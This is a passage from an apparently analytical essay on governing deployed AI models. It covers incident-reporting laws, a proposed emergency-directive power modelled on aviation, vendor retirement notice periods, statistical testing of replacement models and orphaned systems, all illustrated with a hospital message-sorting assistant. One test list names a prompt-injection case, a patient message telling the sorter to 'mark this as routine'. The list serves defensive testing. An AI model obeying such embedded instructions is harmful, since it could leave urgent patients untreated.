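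| AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | The model's provider, to the European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A large frontier developer, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

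Under the AI Act, these are outer limits. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably contributed, and it may send an incomplete report first. A hospital that only uses the system must immediately inform both the provider and the authority. The duties for high-risk systems will matter only once the postponed rules start in December 2027, and they appear not to cover systems that are exempt because of their age. If the message sorter is a medical device, the hospital's supplier would instead report most incidents under the device rules, which have similar deadlines.

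Some of these deadlines compare well with aviation's, but the rules differ more in which events must be reported. For harm to people, the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health. The JetBlue flight, with its 22 minor injuries, might not have qualified. If the hospital's assistant marked a stroke as routine and a nurse found the message that evening, before the patient came to harm, nobody would have to report it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set a much higher threshold for reporting. They cover events such as a developer losing control of a model and someone being hurt, so an ordinary missed diagnosis would not count, even if the patient died.

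The aviation industry learns a great deal from events in which nobody dies. A reporting system that covers only serious harm will reveal a shared fault later, after more people have encountered it.

A report is also of limited use unless someone can act on it for every affected operator. Under the AI Act, a national authority can require the provider of a non-compliant high-risk system to correct, withdraw or recall it. The provider must then correct all the affected systems it has supplied in the European Union. For a single product, this is close to an airworthiness directive. But if ten companies have built message sorters on one model, the authorities may have to deal with ten providers, and a hospital that built its own sorter would be an eleventh provider.

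The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act or reduce a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society, and can restrict or withdraw the model. A model that misreads some patients' medicines would probably not pose a systemic risk, and withdrawing it would also harm thousands of users who have nothing to do with medicine. Authorities in California and New York can seek fines from developers that fail to report, but neither state's law lets them order a correction in the products built on a model. For now, nobody in either place can issue a single order requiring every operator of a model to correct a fault in its own use of it.

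### The case for AI directives

The second part of the FAA's test is whether other products of the same type are likely to have the fault. This is often easier to establish for an AI model than for an aircraft, because faithful copies of a snapshot contain the same numbers, while two A320s have different histories of flights, repairs and weather. If one hospital's model overlooks a medicine because of something in its weights, every other hospital's copy has the same weakness. An authority could confirm the fault in an afternoon by sending the same messages to the same snapshot.

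A shared reporting system would also find rare faults sooner. Suppose a fault affects one message in 100,000. A hospital that receives 3,000 messages a week would see it about one and a half times a year, with only about a 6% chance of seeing it twice in a given three-month period. Its staff would probably treat each case as an isolated mistake. Across 200 hospitals of the same size, the fault would occur about six times a week. If staff recognised and reported the errors, anyone who could see all the reports would have a pattern to investigate within days.

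Without a directive, the other 199 hospitals depend on the vendor to tell them about the fault. A vendor has good reason to repair a fault, but less reason to disclose it to customers who have not complained. A public authority could also require operators to act when they would otherwise ignore a vendor's email.

### Objections and replies

The vendor can sometimes repair a hosted model centrally, and for a fault in the serving software this is clearly the best answer. Anthropic did not need hundreds of hospitals to act when it corrected its misrouted requests in September 2025. But a central repair to the weights would change a snapshot that operators chose because it would stay the same, and would void their test results. The fault may also come from combining the model with a certain kind of prompt or data that the vendor can't see. Waymo controls its whole system and still had to repair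 its handling of closed lanes more than once. A directive could require the vendor to make the central repair and operators to limit the use and test again. It would be more clearly necessary for open-weight models, since the vendor cannot change copies on other people's computers.

*A model has too many different uses for one order to suit them all.* A model that overlooks blood thinners is dangerous in a hospital but harmless in a program that writes birthday poems. Aviation handles a smaller version of this problem by limiting which aircraft a directive applies to. The A320 directive named a whole family of aircraft but required work only on some configurations. An AI directive could name both a model and a use, such as sorting patients' messages. It could also accept alternative ways to comply, because a hospital might already have a filter that catches the problem.

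This reply is only partly convincing. Two A320s with the same part number are similar enough for Airbus to write one repair procedure for both, but two hospitals may use the same model with different prompts, languages and lists of medicines. An authority could safely order both hospitals to stop using the model for a certain kind of message, but could seldom prescribe a repair that works for both. Early AI directives would therefore have to rely mainly on tests and limits on use.

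*AI regulators have no register of operators.* The FAA, by contrast, could send its emergency order to all known US owners and operators of the affected aircraft. The European Union's planned database of high-risk systems will help for some uses, but it will not list every organisation that runs a given model. Vendors of hosted models know which accounts send requests to each snapshot, so a law could require them to forward a directive to those accounts within hours. Product makers would then have to forward it to their own customers. A register for a few dangerous uses, starting with hospitals and other emergency services, would be much easier to build than one for all AI.

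Every model makes mistakes, so regulators would need a threshold for deciding which ones are unsafe. The hospital's safety case already accepts that the assistant will miss up to 1% of urgent messages. A directive would make sense when a reproducible pattern of mistakes breaks such a limit for an identifiable group of people. For example, the assistant might meet the 1% limit overall but miss half of the head injuries in patients on blood thinners. The threshold would still require judgement, as the words "unsafe condition" do in aviation.

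*Publishing a fault tells attackers how to exploit it.* This is a real danger if the fault lets outsiders steal records or manipulate the system. The FAA sent the A320 order directly to owners and operators on 28 November, effective on receipt, and published it in the Federal Register only on 5 January. An AI authority could similarly reduce the risk by giving operators time to act before it published the details. With thousands of recipients, though, it should assume that the details would leak.

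The arguments support a narrow power. Directives make most sense where a mistake can kill or seriously injure someone, many operators share a model, and an authority already understands the work. Medical regulators could start with hospitals. A general AI authority that issued orders to everyone from banks to toy makers would need expertise in all those fields, and operators might start to ignore frequent notices that rarely concerned them.

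### A sample directive

An emergency directive for the message sorter might read as follows. The model and the fault are invented.

> **Emergency Directive 2028-01.** This directive applies to every operator that uses the model Example-4, snapshot of 3 March 2027, to sort patients' messages by urgency, including in a product supplied by another company. If a medicines list gives a blood thinner by its brand name, the model may overlook it and mark a message about a head injury as routine, although the patient could be bleeding inside the skull. From 18:00 on 14 January 2028, a nurse must read any message from a patient who takes a blood thinner before the system may mark it as routine. By 18:00 on 15 January, a nurse must also review every such message that the system marked as routine in the previous 14 days. An operator may stop having nurses check new messages after a corrected system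 marks all of 300 new test messages about head injuries in such patients as urgent and the operator repeats any other tests that the correction affects. An operator may use another method or deadline only after the authority approves it in writing. Within seven days, each operator must report to the authority and the vendor what it has done and how many urgent messages the system had missed.

The limit comes first because a corrected model may not be ready. If one message in 20 comes from a patient on blood thinners, the hospital's nurses would have up to 150 extra messages to read each week, which is manageable for a month or two. The test uses 300 messages because, by the rule of three, a system that misses none of them probably has a true miss rate below 1% for such messages.

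The order to reread old messages has no counterpart in the A320 directive, because a flight that has landed safely needs no correction. But a patient whose message the assistant wrongly marked as routine yesterday may still be at home waiting for a reply, so the hospital needs records that let it find her.

The hospital can arrange some of this without waiting for a new law. Its contract can require the vendor and any product maker to report dangerous faults found by other customers, using a phone number that someone answers at night. It can ask other hospitals that use the same model to share near misses. It should also practise restricting the assistant's use for one group of patients, because nurses will need to know which messages to read and who can change the filter as soon as a warning arrives.

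## Replacing a model that its vendor is retiring

The hospital may never receive an emergency directive, but if each model lasts 14 months, it will have to replace the model in its message sorter about eight times in ten years. The vendor sets each retirement date, and by then the hospital must find a successor, show that it is safe for patients and switch over. Whether it can meet that deadline depends on how much notice it gets and how much of its earlier safety evidence it can reuse.

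### Notice periods on paper and in practice

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft all publish policies on retiring models:

| Company | Published policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models |
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models; three months for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews |
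| Google Cloud | Announces the date once the next stable version is out, with no stated minimum; blocks new access one month before |
| Microsoft | Sets the date at launch, normally 18 months ahead; sends a reminder at least 60 days before, or 30 days for previews |

OpenAI's policy promises six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, all generally available, would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving customers only three months. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI's entry gives no reason for the short notice. The last weeks also fall over Christmas and New Year, when few hospitals have doctors to spare for testing.

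OpenAI's *Deprecations*, in an August 2026 version of the same page, explains other retirements. It cites "declining usage" for one round, and better reliability and an easier choice of models for another. That version did not list image models among those with three months' notice, but OpenAI has since added them. In November it gave customers of one image model three months' notice, although those who adopted the model before the change could reasonably have expected six.

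Anthropic's policy has changed more. In autumn 2024, it promised at least six months' notice and gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. Only the old Claude 1 family had a 60-day notice period, because few customers still used it. Now 60 days is the minimum notice for every public model, and the dates for newer models are "tentative".

Anthropic's list of past retirements shows that it began giving customers less notice in August 2025. Retirements announced in January and June 2025 came with about six months' notice. In August, customers of Claude Sonnet 3.5 got only 76 days, and the last six announcements, from December 2025 to November 2026, gave between 60 and 62. A hospital that chose Sonnet 3.5 in autumn 2024 because of the six-month promise would have had less than half that time. Anthropic kept its guarantee that the model would be available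 until June 2025, but its promise of six months' notice ended before it retired the model.

Microsoft's approach is the most predictable, because customers can plan from the first day. Microsoft doesn't extend retirement dates. However, it names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, reasoning that an earlier choice might no longer be the best one. Its schedule from June 2026 also gives GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only about 12 months instead of 18.

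Organisations that pass on somebody else's model often give less notice than the vendor:

- GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its programming assistant 25 days.
- RWTH Aachen IT Center (2026), which serves a German university, gave its users 12 days' notice of losing GPT-4o.
- GitHub (2026) closed GitHub Models, an entire service for reaching many vendors' models, with 29 days' notice.

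Before closing the service, GitHub scheduled two short outages so that customers could discover what still depended on it. The hospital could similarly block its old model for an hour while nurses read every message. Any forgotten program that still calls the model would then fail while the hospital can easily undo the change.

The notice also has to reach the right person. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own interface, but advises customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them instead of waiting for an email. An email may also go to an engineer who has since left the hospital. OpenAI and Microsoft publish retirement dates in machine-readable form, so the hospital can have a program check them every day and alert whoever is on duty.

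### Different dates on different clouds

A model's retirement date can depend on where the customer buys it. For models that Microsoft sells, the dates below come from its June schedule.

| Model | Retirement at the developer | Retirement elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 at Microsoft |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027 at Microsoft |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 9 October 2026 at Databricks |

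Two services from the same company can retire a model on different dates. Google Cloud planned to retire the image model Imagen 4 on 30 June 2026, while Google's Gemini interface kept it until 17 August, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026). In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a question on Google's developer forum, a customer reports that one Google page gave 20 October 2026 as the model's retirement date and another gave no date.

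These differences can help an operator. A hospital that needed more time with Claude Sonnet 4 could have gained nearly four months by moving to Databricks, a data and cloud company. But Databricks runs the model on different serving software, so the hospital would have needed to do some testing after the move.

Some cloud providers also switch customers to another model automatically. Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy* states that when a vendor gives too little notice, Databricks temporarily redirects requests to a similar version if the price is the same and the new version is compatible with existing programs. For example, it planned to answer requests for Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro from March to June 2026. Microsoft upgrades many deployments automatically when a model retires. In March 2026, it moved customers of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. It had not previously offered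 GPT-5.1 for that type of deployment, so customers could have tested the model beforehand only through another type.

Microsoft lets customers turn off automatic upgrades, in which case the deployment stops working on the retirement date. The hospital should choose that setting and make sure any error sends the message to a nurse. For most customers, an answer from a similar model is better than an error, but for the hospital it is worse, because an untested model would be sorting messages and nothing on the screens would show it.

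### Fine-tuned models and missing replacements

An operator that has fine-tuned a model can lose more than an operator that has only written a prompt. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of a model when it retires the base model, so every version that customers have trained from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working in January. Digital Matters notes that customers will then have no OpenAI base model left to fine-tune.

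OpenAI has also brought forward the deadline for new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027 to 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). A hospital that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the last day could use the resulting model for about a month.

OpenAI's wording has made planning harder. It says that fine-tuned models will keep working until the base model is "deprecated", but elsewhere on the same page it uses that word for the announcement of a retirement, not the shutdown. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) also found two entries on the page from 2023 which say that retiring base models does not affect fine-tuned versions. That was true of those rounds of retirements, but a hurried reader could easily assume it still applies.

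In an email quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI says it is ending the service because newer models follow instructions and formats much better, so fewer customers need fine-tuning. That may well be true of most customers, but it doesn't help one whose fine-tuned model does a narrow job well and whose prompt for a newer model doesn't yet match it.

Microsoft shows that longer support is possible. It plans to keep existing fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 running until October 2027, a year after it retires the base models. Hundreds of its customers use fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Only existing customers can keep training these models, so a hospital that trained its model at OpenAI can't rely on moving to Microsoft now.

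If the hospital has fine-tuned its sorter, it should save the training examples before the model disappears. It can put some of them into the successor's prompt and test the successor on others, but it should not use the same examples for both.

Occasionally a vendor offers no replacement. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut down its Sora 2 video models in September, and listed no replacement. A vendor can also change which replacement it recommends. In August, OpenAI recommended that customers of GPT-5 move to GPT-5.6 Sol. By early December, it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead, though the shutdown date had not changed. A hospital that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it, but would probably have to replace it sooner than GPT-6.1 Sol.

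### How a better model can make new mistakes

Vendors describe successors as more capable, and on average they usually are. An average can still hide mistakes that the old model didn't make. Suppose the hospital tests two models on the same 10,000 messages. The old one gets 92% right and the new one 95%:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 9,000 | 200 | 9,200 |
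| **Old model wrong** | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| **Total** | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The new model corrects 500 of the old model's mistakes and makes 200 new ones, which researchers call "negative flips". The accuracy figures, 92% for the old model and 95% for the new one, are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 500.

Three simple measures describe them:

- **Negative flip rate** is the share of all cases that turn from right to wrong: 200 / 10,000 = 2%.
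- **Backward compatibility** is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right: 9,000 / 9,200 = 97.8%.
- **Relative flip rate** compares the reversals with the number that would occur if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. That number is 92% × 5% of 10,000, or 460, so the relative rate is 200 / 460 = 0.43. A value near 1 means that the new model's errors have almost nothing to do with the old one's.

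McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired results, would leave little doubt that the new model makes fewer mistakes overall. It divides the difference between the 500 corrections and the 200 new mistakes by the square root of their sum, which gives about 11, and anything above 2 would be convincing. But the test gives every message equal weight. If the corrections are mostly routine messages that the old model wrongly called urgent, and the new mistakes include missed strokes, the hospital should reject the new model even though it makes fewer mistakes.

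Reversals are also more dangerous than their number suggests because people adapt to a model's weaknesses. After a year, the nurses know that the old assistant is poor at children's rashes, so they reread those messages carefully. They don't do this for the kinds of message it always sorted correctly. The hospital's filter has the same problem, since the staff wrote its rules to catch the old model's mistakes.

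The hospital should therefore count messages that change from "urgent" to "routine" separately from all other changes, and have doctors read each one. It should also run the old model twice on the same messages. If the old model labels 1% of them differently the second time, some of the apparent reversals are ordinary variation. A reversal that appears in every repeated run is more worrying than one that appears once.

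### Prompts and safety behaviour

A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with the next. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, costs less per word than either, according to Digital Matters. But unlike them, it reasons by default before answering, which can slow it down, raise the total cost and break tool calls in older programs. In *Is GPT 4.1 Mini API getting retired?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer asked for models that are "fast, literal, boring, predictable", which are qualities a message sorter needs.

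Microsoft has published a six-step process for such migrations. According to The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026), Microsoft warns that a new model can lengthen summaries, leave out fields or call tools in a different order without causing a recorded error. In its example, an invented retailer tests a successor, finds during a small live trial that it sometimes answers too slowly, and ends up using the new model for one task and the old one for another. The hospital could similarly move adults' messages first, but it could not keep using both models after the retirement date.

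General accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal changes in how the successor behaves when a message is difficult or hostile. For the message sorter, the hospital should test at least these cases:

- A patient describes self-harm. A model with stricter rules might reply with a refusal or a helpline number instead of the single word "urgent".
- A message contains an instruction, such as "mark this as routine". The successor might obey it where the old model didn't.
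- The medicines list is blank because another system has failed. The prompt tells the assistant to send such messages to a nurse, but a more confident model might guess.
- A message is ambiguous. The hospital's safety case may rely on the assistant choosing "urgent" when it is unsure, and the successor may lean the other way.

Each test case needs many versions in different words. If the successor passes them all with the old prompt, the prompt doesn't need rewriting. If the hospital does change the prompt, it must rerun the whole set, because a sentence that fixes one problem can cause another.

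The hospital should store its prompts and tests on its own computers. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, and for its service for storing reusable prompts. A customer that kept its tests and prompts there and relied on GPT-5 would have had to move them by then, less than two weeks before it lost the model.

### How much old evidence a successor inherits

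In the strictest view, a new model needs a new safety case. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) describes this as current practice for retrained models and argues that the work should be proportionate to the change. It proposes keeping some parts of the safety case fixed and reassessing the rest, an idea borrowed from transfer learning, in which engineers retrain only a few layers of a neural network.

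The process begins when a monitor or a developer signals that a change is needed. People who understand the safety case then work out which parts of it the change affects. Sometimes they can avoid retraining by restricting the system's use. If they have to retrain, they choose a method that keeps as much of the existing evidence valid as possible. The paper sets out a concept and some open problems, with no measurements of how much work the process would save.

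A customer of a hosted model can't choose how the vendor trains the successor, and the vendor doesn't reveal which layers have changed. But the six stages of the safety method that Picardi and colleagues build on still help to sort the hospital's evidence:

| Stage | What the hospital has | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of what the assistant does and how it could harm patients | Yes, after a check for new hazards |
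| Requirements | The limit of 1% on missed urgent messages | Yes |
| Data | Messages that doctors have labelled | Yes, if they are recent and the new model has not seen them in training |
| Model learning | Whatever the vendor has published about the old model | No |
| Verification | The old model's test results | Not directly |
| Deployment | The chest-pain filter and the nurses' evening sample | The filter's results do; the nurses' habits may not |

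The hospital can reuse some of the verification evidence indirectly. An urgent message that the new model misses is either one that the old model also missed or a reversal. This gives a simple limit:

**new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + reversal rate**

Here the reversal rate is the share of urgent messages that the old model marked correctly and the new one misses. Measuring it takes little of doctors' time, because they need to read only the messages that the old model marked urgent and the new one marks routine.

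If the hospital has saved the old model's answers, it can do this on the day the notice arrives. Six months of records contain about 78,000 messages, about 3,900 of them urgent. If the new model produces no reversals on the urgent ones, the rule of three puts the reversal rate below 3 / 3,900, or about 0.08%. If earlier tests had reliably shown that the old model missed at most 0.7% of urgent messages, the new one would miss at most about 0.78%, within the 1% limit.

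The shortcut has three weaknesses. Each of its two parts holds with 95% confidence, so the guaranteed confidence in the total is only 90%. It also depends on the old evidence still being sound, so any problem that has developed since, such as a new children's clinic, affects the new result too. Finally, it works only if reversals are rare. At the 2% rate in the earlier example, 78 of the 3,900 messages would be reversals, and the hospital would learn very little from the old model's good record.

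### How many tests fit into the notice period

For a direct test, the number of messages depends on how rare a failure the hospital wants to rule out. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants that chance to be at most 5% when p is one in 1,000:

**0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995**

Supporting the existing claim, that the assistant misses at most 1% of urgent messages, takes about 300 tests without a failure. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises that to about 3,000. Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice of Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement, from 30 September to 30 November 2026, so completing 3,000 tests in that time would mean running about 50 a day.

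A single failure ruins this test, so the hospital may want to allow for a few. It has to decide how many before it starts:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Tests a day for 61 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 49 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 78 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 103 |

Allowing no failures in 3,000 tests would reject many acceptable models. A model that fails once in 2,000 cases, half the maximum acceptable rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. Even one that fails once in 10,000 cases would be rejected about a quarter of the time.

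A computer can run the tests in minutes, but establishing the right answers takes much longer. If a doctor needs five minutes to label each message, 3,000 messages take 250 hours. The hospital also receives only about 150 urgent messages a week, so it would need 20 weeks to collect 3,000 new ones, more than twice the notice period. It therefore has to collect and label messages continuously, before any notice arrives.

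Some of the saved messages must come from the random samples that doctors label for monitoring. If the hospital saves only the messages that the old assistant marked as urgent, the collection will contain none of the urgent messages it missed. The successor could then miss all the same kinds of urgent messages and still pass.

The hospital needs a separate set of messages for adjusting the prompt. If it rewrites the prompt after every failure and repeats the final test until the successor passes, 3,000 correct answers are much weaker evidence of how it will handle new messages, because the prompt may have been fitted to the ones in the test.

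With Sonnet 4.5's dates, the hospital's calendar might look like this:

| Dates | Work |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Receive the notice; find every program that uses the model |
| 1–7 October | Compare the successor with saved answers; check its speed, format and settings |
| 8–18 October | Adjust the prompt, using the practice messages |
| 19 October–1 November | Run the final test; doctors review the failures and approve or reject the model |
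| 2–29 November | Give the successor a tenth of live messages, with the old model in reserve |
| 30 November | The old model stops |

The final test gets two weeks instead of 61 days, so doctors would have to label 214 messages a day to get through all 3,000. The staged release is also unsatisfactory, because the successor's share would jump from 10% to 100% overnight, just as the old model became unavailable. There is no time for a second candidate if the first fails, or for the three-month retest that the hospital would prefer.

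A team can gain time by starting work on the replacement before the retirement notice arrives, although the vendor may not have released the successor by then. Anthropic, for example, recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tentative retirement dates normally fall a year after a model's release, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 came out on 28 September, two days before the notice. By the same reasoning, Sonnet 5 had been available since the end of June.

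The hospital could have tested Sonnet 5 over the summer and had it ready when the notice came. Sonnet 5 may retire about three months sooner than Sonnet 5.5, but the hospital would have had time for a full test and a staged release. A hospital that always keeps one tested successor in reserve can switch when a retirement notice arrives, then start testing the next candidate without a deadline. However, it has to pay to test some models it never uses.

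### A replacement ordered by the government

A customer may also have to replace a model that its vendor is willing to keep supplying. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch suppliers. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

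Six months is about three times the notice that Anthropic gives customers before retiring a model, but the job was larger. In an ordinary retirement, customers can usually move to the vendor's next model, which has a similar interface and comes with a migration guide. The restrictions ruled out every Claude model at the same time. The Pentagon had been using Claude on classified networks, where a new supplier needs security approval before anyone can start testing. The restrictions also covered contractors' work for the department, so officials had to find Claude inside products that other companies had built.

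Hospitals could face the same problem on a smaller scale if a regulator banned a vendor, a sanctions rule took effect or a contract dispute ended badly. A successor from the same vendor would not help, so the tested model in reserve should at least sometimes come from a different company, even though its mistakes will probably overlap less with the current model's and more of them will be reversals.

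### How long vendors should keep old models

Vendors have sound reasons to retire models quickly, one being that old models take up computing capacity. Each extra model also needs its own support, evaluation and safety monitoring, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. The same article reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said that retiring models lets it concentrate on "improving the models most people use today", as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* reports.

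Both companies also describe their newer models as safer. This is a serious argument for replacing an old model when attackers have learned to exploit its weaknesses, but it is weaker for the hospital's purpose. Vendors mostly measure safety by whether a model resists misuse, and a model can get better at that while getting worse at recognising a stroke. Every change also invalidates evidence that took months to collect.

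Operators made similar complaints in *Deprecation notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum about a long list of retirements in April 2026. One had spent a lot of time adjusting fine-tuned models and thought that removing them made the service less reliable, although OpenAI had given "reliability" as its reason. Another said that the short notice would push them towards other suppliers or open models. People who post in such threads have a grievance, so their views are weak evidence of what customers in general think, but their objection is sound because a model's reliability for an operator includes whether it will still be available next year.

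Some of this conflict is about price. OpenAI says customers may in some cases be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. Microsoft's extra year for fine-tuned models also suggests that long support is technically feasible. A vendor that won't keep an old model running at any price should say so before the hospital signs the contract.

Longer notice, by contrast, need not use extra capacity. Anthropic could have announced on 31 May that Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, and served it for exactly as long as it did. The vendor would give up the freedom to decide late. It could still announce the date before recommending a successor, which answers its best objection, Microsoft's, that nobody can sensibly recommend one so early. Sonnet 5.5, for example, did not exist in May. Sixty days' notice doesn't cover even the hospital's retest, but with six months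 the hospital could use three for the retest and two for the staged release, leaving one in case the first candidate fails.

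## Running a system after its vendor has stopped support

When a vendor retires a hosted model, it stops working and the hospital has to act that day. If the model runs on the hospital's own computers, it keeps sorting messages exactly as before, even after its developer loses interest or goes bankrupt. The hospital may not notice that support has ended until the model needs a repair.

Suppose in the fourth year the hospital gets tired of changing models and buys a message sorter built on an open-weight model, which it runs on its own computers. A small product maker supplies the prompt, the filter and the serving software, but closes two years later. The hospital still has everything it bought, but nobody will fix security holes in the serving software or collect reports of mistakes from other hospitals. The sorter is now an orphaned system, meaning one that is still in use but whose design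 no organisation takes responsibility for.

### End of support in ordinary software

A network device is unsupported once its manufacturer stops monitoring it for defects and stops issuing fixes, according to *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Without that monitoring, customers may not learn that a defect exists.

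Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. The computers kept working, and owners who weren't ready to move could get security updates for longer. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* gives the terms for households, and Jungco (2026), in *Windows 10 ESU Cheat Sheet*, gives the prices for organisations:

| Customer | Price | Updates until |
|---|---|---|
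| Household | $30 once for up to ten computers, or 1,000 reward points, or free for users who sync their settings | 12 October 2027 |
| Organisation, first year | $61 per computer | 13 October 2026 |
| Organisation, second year | $122 per computer | 12 October 2027 |
| Organisation, third year | $244 per computer | 10 October 2028 |

A hospital with 1,000 old computers would pay $427,000 over the three years. Joining late would not save money, because a customer who starts in the second year must also pay for the first. The fee covers only security fixes. Microsoft describes the programme as a "temporary bridge", and the price doubles each year, which gives managers more reason to finish the move.

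In July 2026, about 17% of Windows computers still ran Windows 10, and 23% of those in healthcare and pharmaceuticals did, according to TechSpot's *One in six Windows PCs still runs Windows 10* (2026). The figures come from Lansweeper, which sells software for keeping track of computers and so benefits from alarm about old systems. It counted an average of 1,903 known vulnerabilities per Windows 10 machine and 652 per Windows 11 machine. Microsoft has also given households a year more support than it first offered, so a vendor can move an end date when enough people keep using the system.

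Where unsupported equipment endangers others, an authority can force its removal. In February 2026, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to get rid of unsupported "edge devices", such as the firewalls and routers that connect a network to the internet. Attackers like these devices because they can reach them from outside and use them to get at newer, supported systems. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* sets out the timetable:

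- Within three months, agencies had to list the devices they own that appear on CISA's end-of-support list.
- Within a year, they must replace those whose support had already ended.
- Within 18 months, they must have removed every unsupported device they identified.
- Within two years, they need a continuous process for finding devices that are about to lose support.

CISA can't fine an agency that misses a deadline, but CISA and the White House budget office track agencies' progress. CISA can also move much faster. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco firewalls, its *ED 25-03* told agencies to disconnect the unsupported ones and upgrade the rest.

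Published dates and forced removal could both work for AI systems. Paid extensions suit them less well. Microsoft can fix a security hole in Windows 10 without changing the results of the hospital's spreadsheets, but the hospital would have to repeat its safety test every time somebody retrained the model. An extension for the message sorter would be most useful if it covered the serving software and the filter and left the weights unchanged.

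### Old medical devices and the handover to the hospital

Hospitals have more experience than most operators with equipment that outlives its support. IMDRF's *Principles and Practices for the Cybersecurity of Legacy Medical Devices* (2023), guidance from a forum of national regulators, divides a device's life into four stages: development, support, limited support and end of support. Confusingly, "end of life" comes before "end of support". It is the point at which the manufacturer stops selling the device and limited support begins. During limited support, the manufacturer and the hospital prepare for a replacement or a handover. At end of support, the manufacturer stops all service.

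From then on, the hospital is mainly responsible for the device's security, although national law may leave the manufacturer with some duties. The hospital has to decide whether to take the device out of use or accept the extra work. To give the hospital time, the manufacturer should announce both dates as early as possible, ideally at purchase. It should also send the information to the hospital. The regulators advise against merely posting it for customers to find. Many operators now learn that way when a hosted model will retire.

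A hospital that keeps the device after the handover is responsible for protecting it. It can add what the guidance calls compensating controls, which are protections that stand in for ones the design lacks. For instance, it might put an old infusion pump on a separate network. But the regulators acknowledge that many organisations don't have the staff for this, and that old devices and their risks can then persist indefinitely.

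To keep the message sorter running, the hospital would need the serving software's source code, the filter's rules, the test messages and somebody who understands them all. It may have the first three if its contract included escrow.

The guidance defines a legacy device as one that nobody can reasonably protect against current security threats, whatever its age. By that standard, an AI model could be a legacy product on the day of its release if attackers already know how to manipulate it and nobody knows how to stop them. The definition covers only security, so underrating children's symptoms would not make a sorter a legacy device, however old it is. The hospital therefore needs its own rule for when an unrepaired medical fault requires retiring the sorter.

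### Orphan aircraft

European aviation law is much stricter about products without a maker. Every aircraft design needs a type certificate, which is the authority's approval of the design, and the holder must keep overseeing the design for as long as the aircraft fly. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists three ways in which an aircraft becomes an orphan: the holder ceases to exist, stops meeting its legal obligations or surrenders the certificate. The type certificate then becomes invalid, and no aircraft of that type can receive a normal certificate of airworthiness. This applies even to an aircraft in perfect condition, because it has no organisation that would do what Airbus did for the A320 in November 2025.

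EASA used to make exceptions. A 2003 regulation let aircraft that had flown under national rules, without a member state's type certificate, keep flying on a restricted certificate of airworthiness, according to EASA's *Specific Airworthiness Specifications*. EASA wrote a specification for each of these designs, and for some orphan aircraft. The EU's 2018 aviation law no longer recognises such specifications as design approval, so EASA stopped issuing them. Aircraft that became orphans before 24 July 2018 and already had a specification may keep flying on a restricted certificate. In an answer last updated in January 2024, EASA says nobody may operate aircraft that became orphans later. However, its undated page on the specifications mentions a permit to fly as an option for orphans, so the ban may have exceptions in practice.

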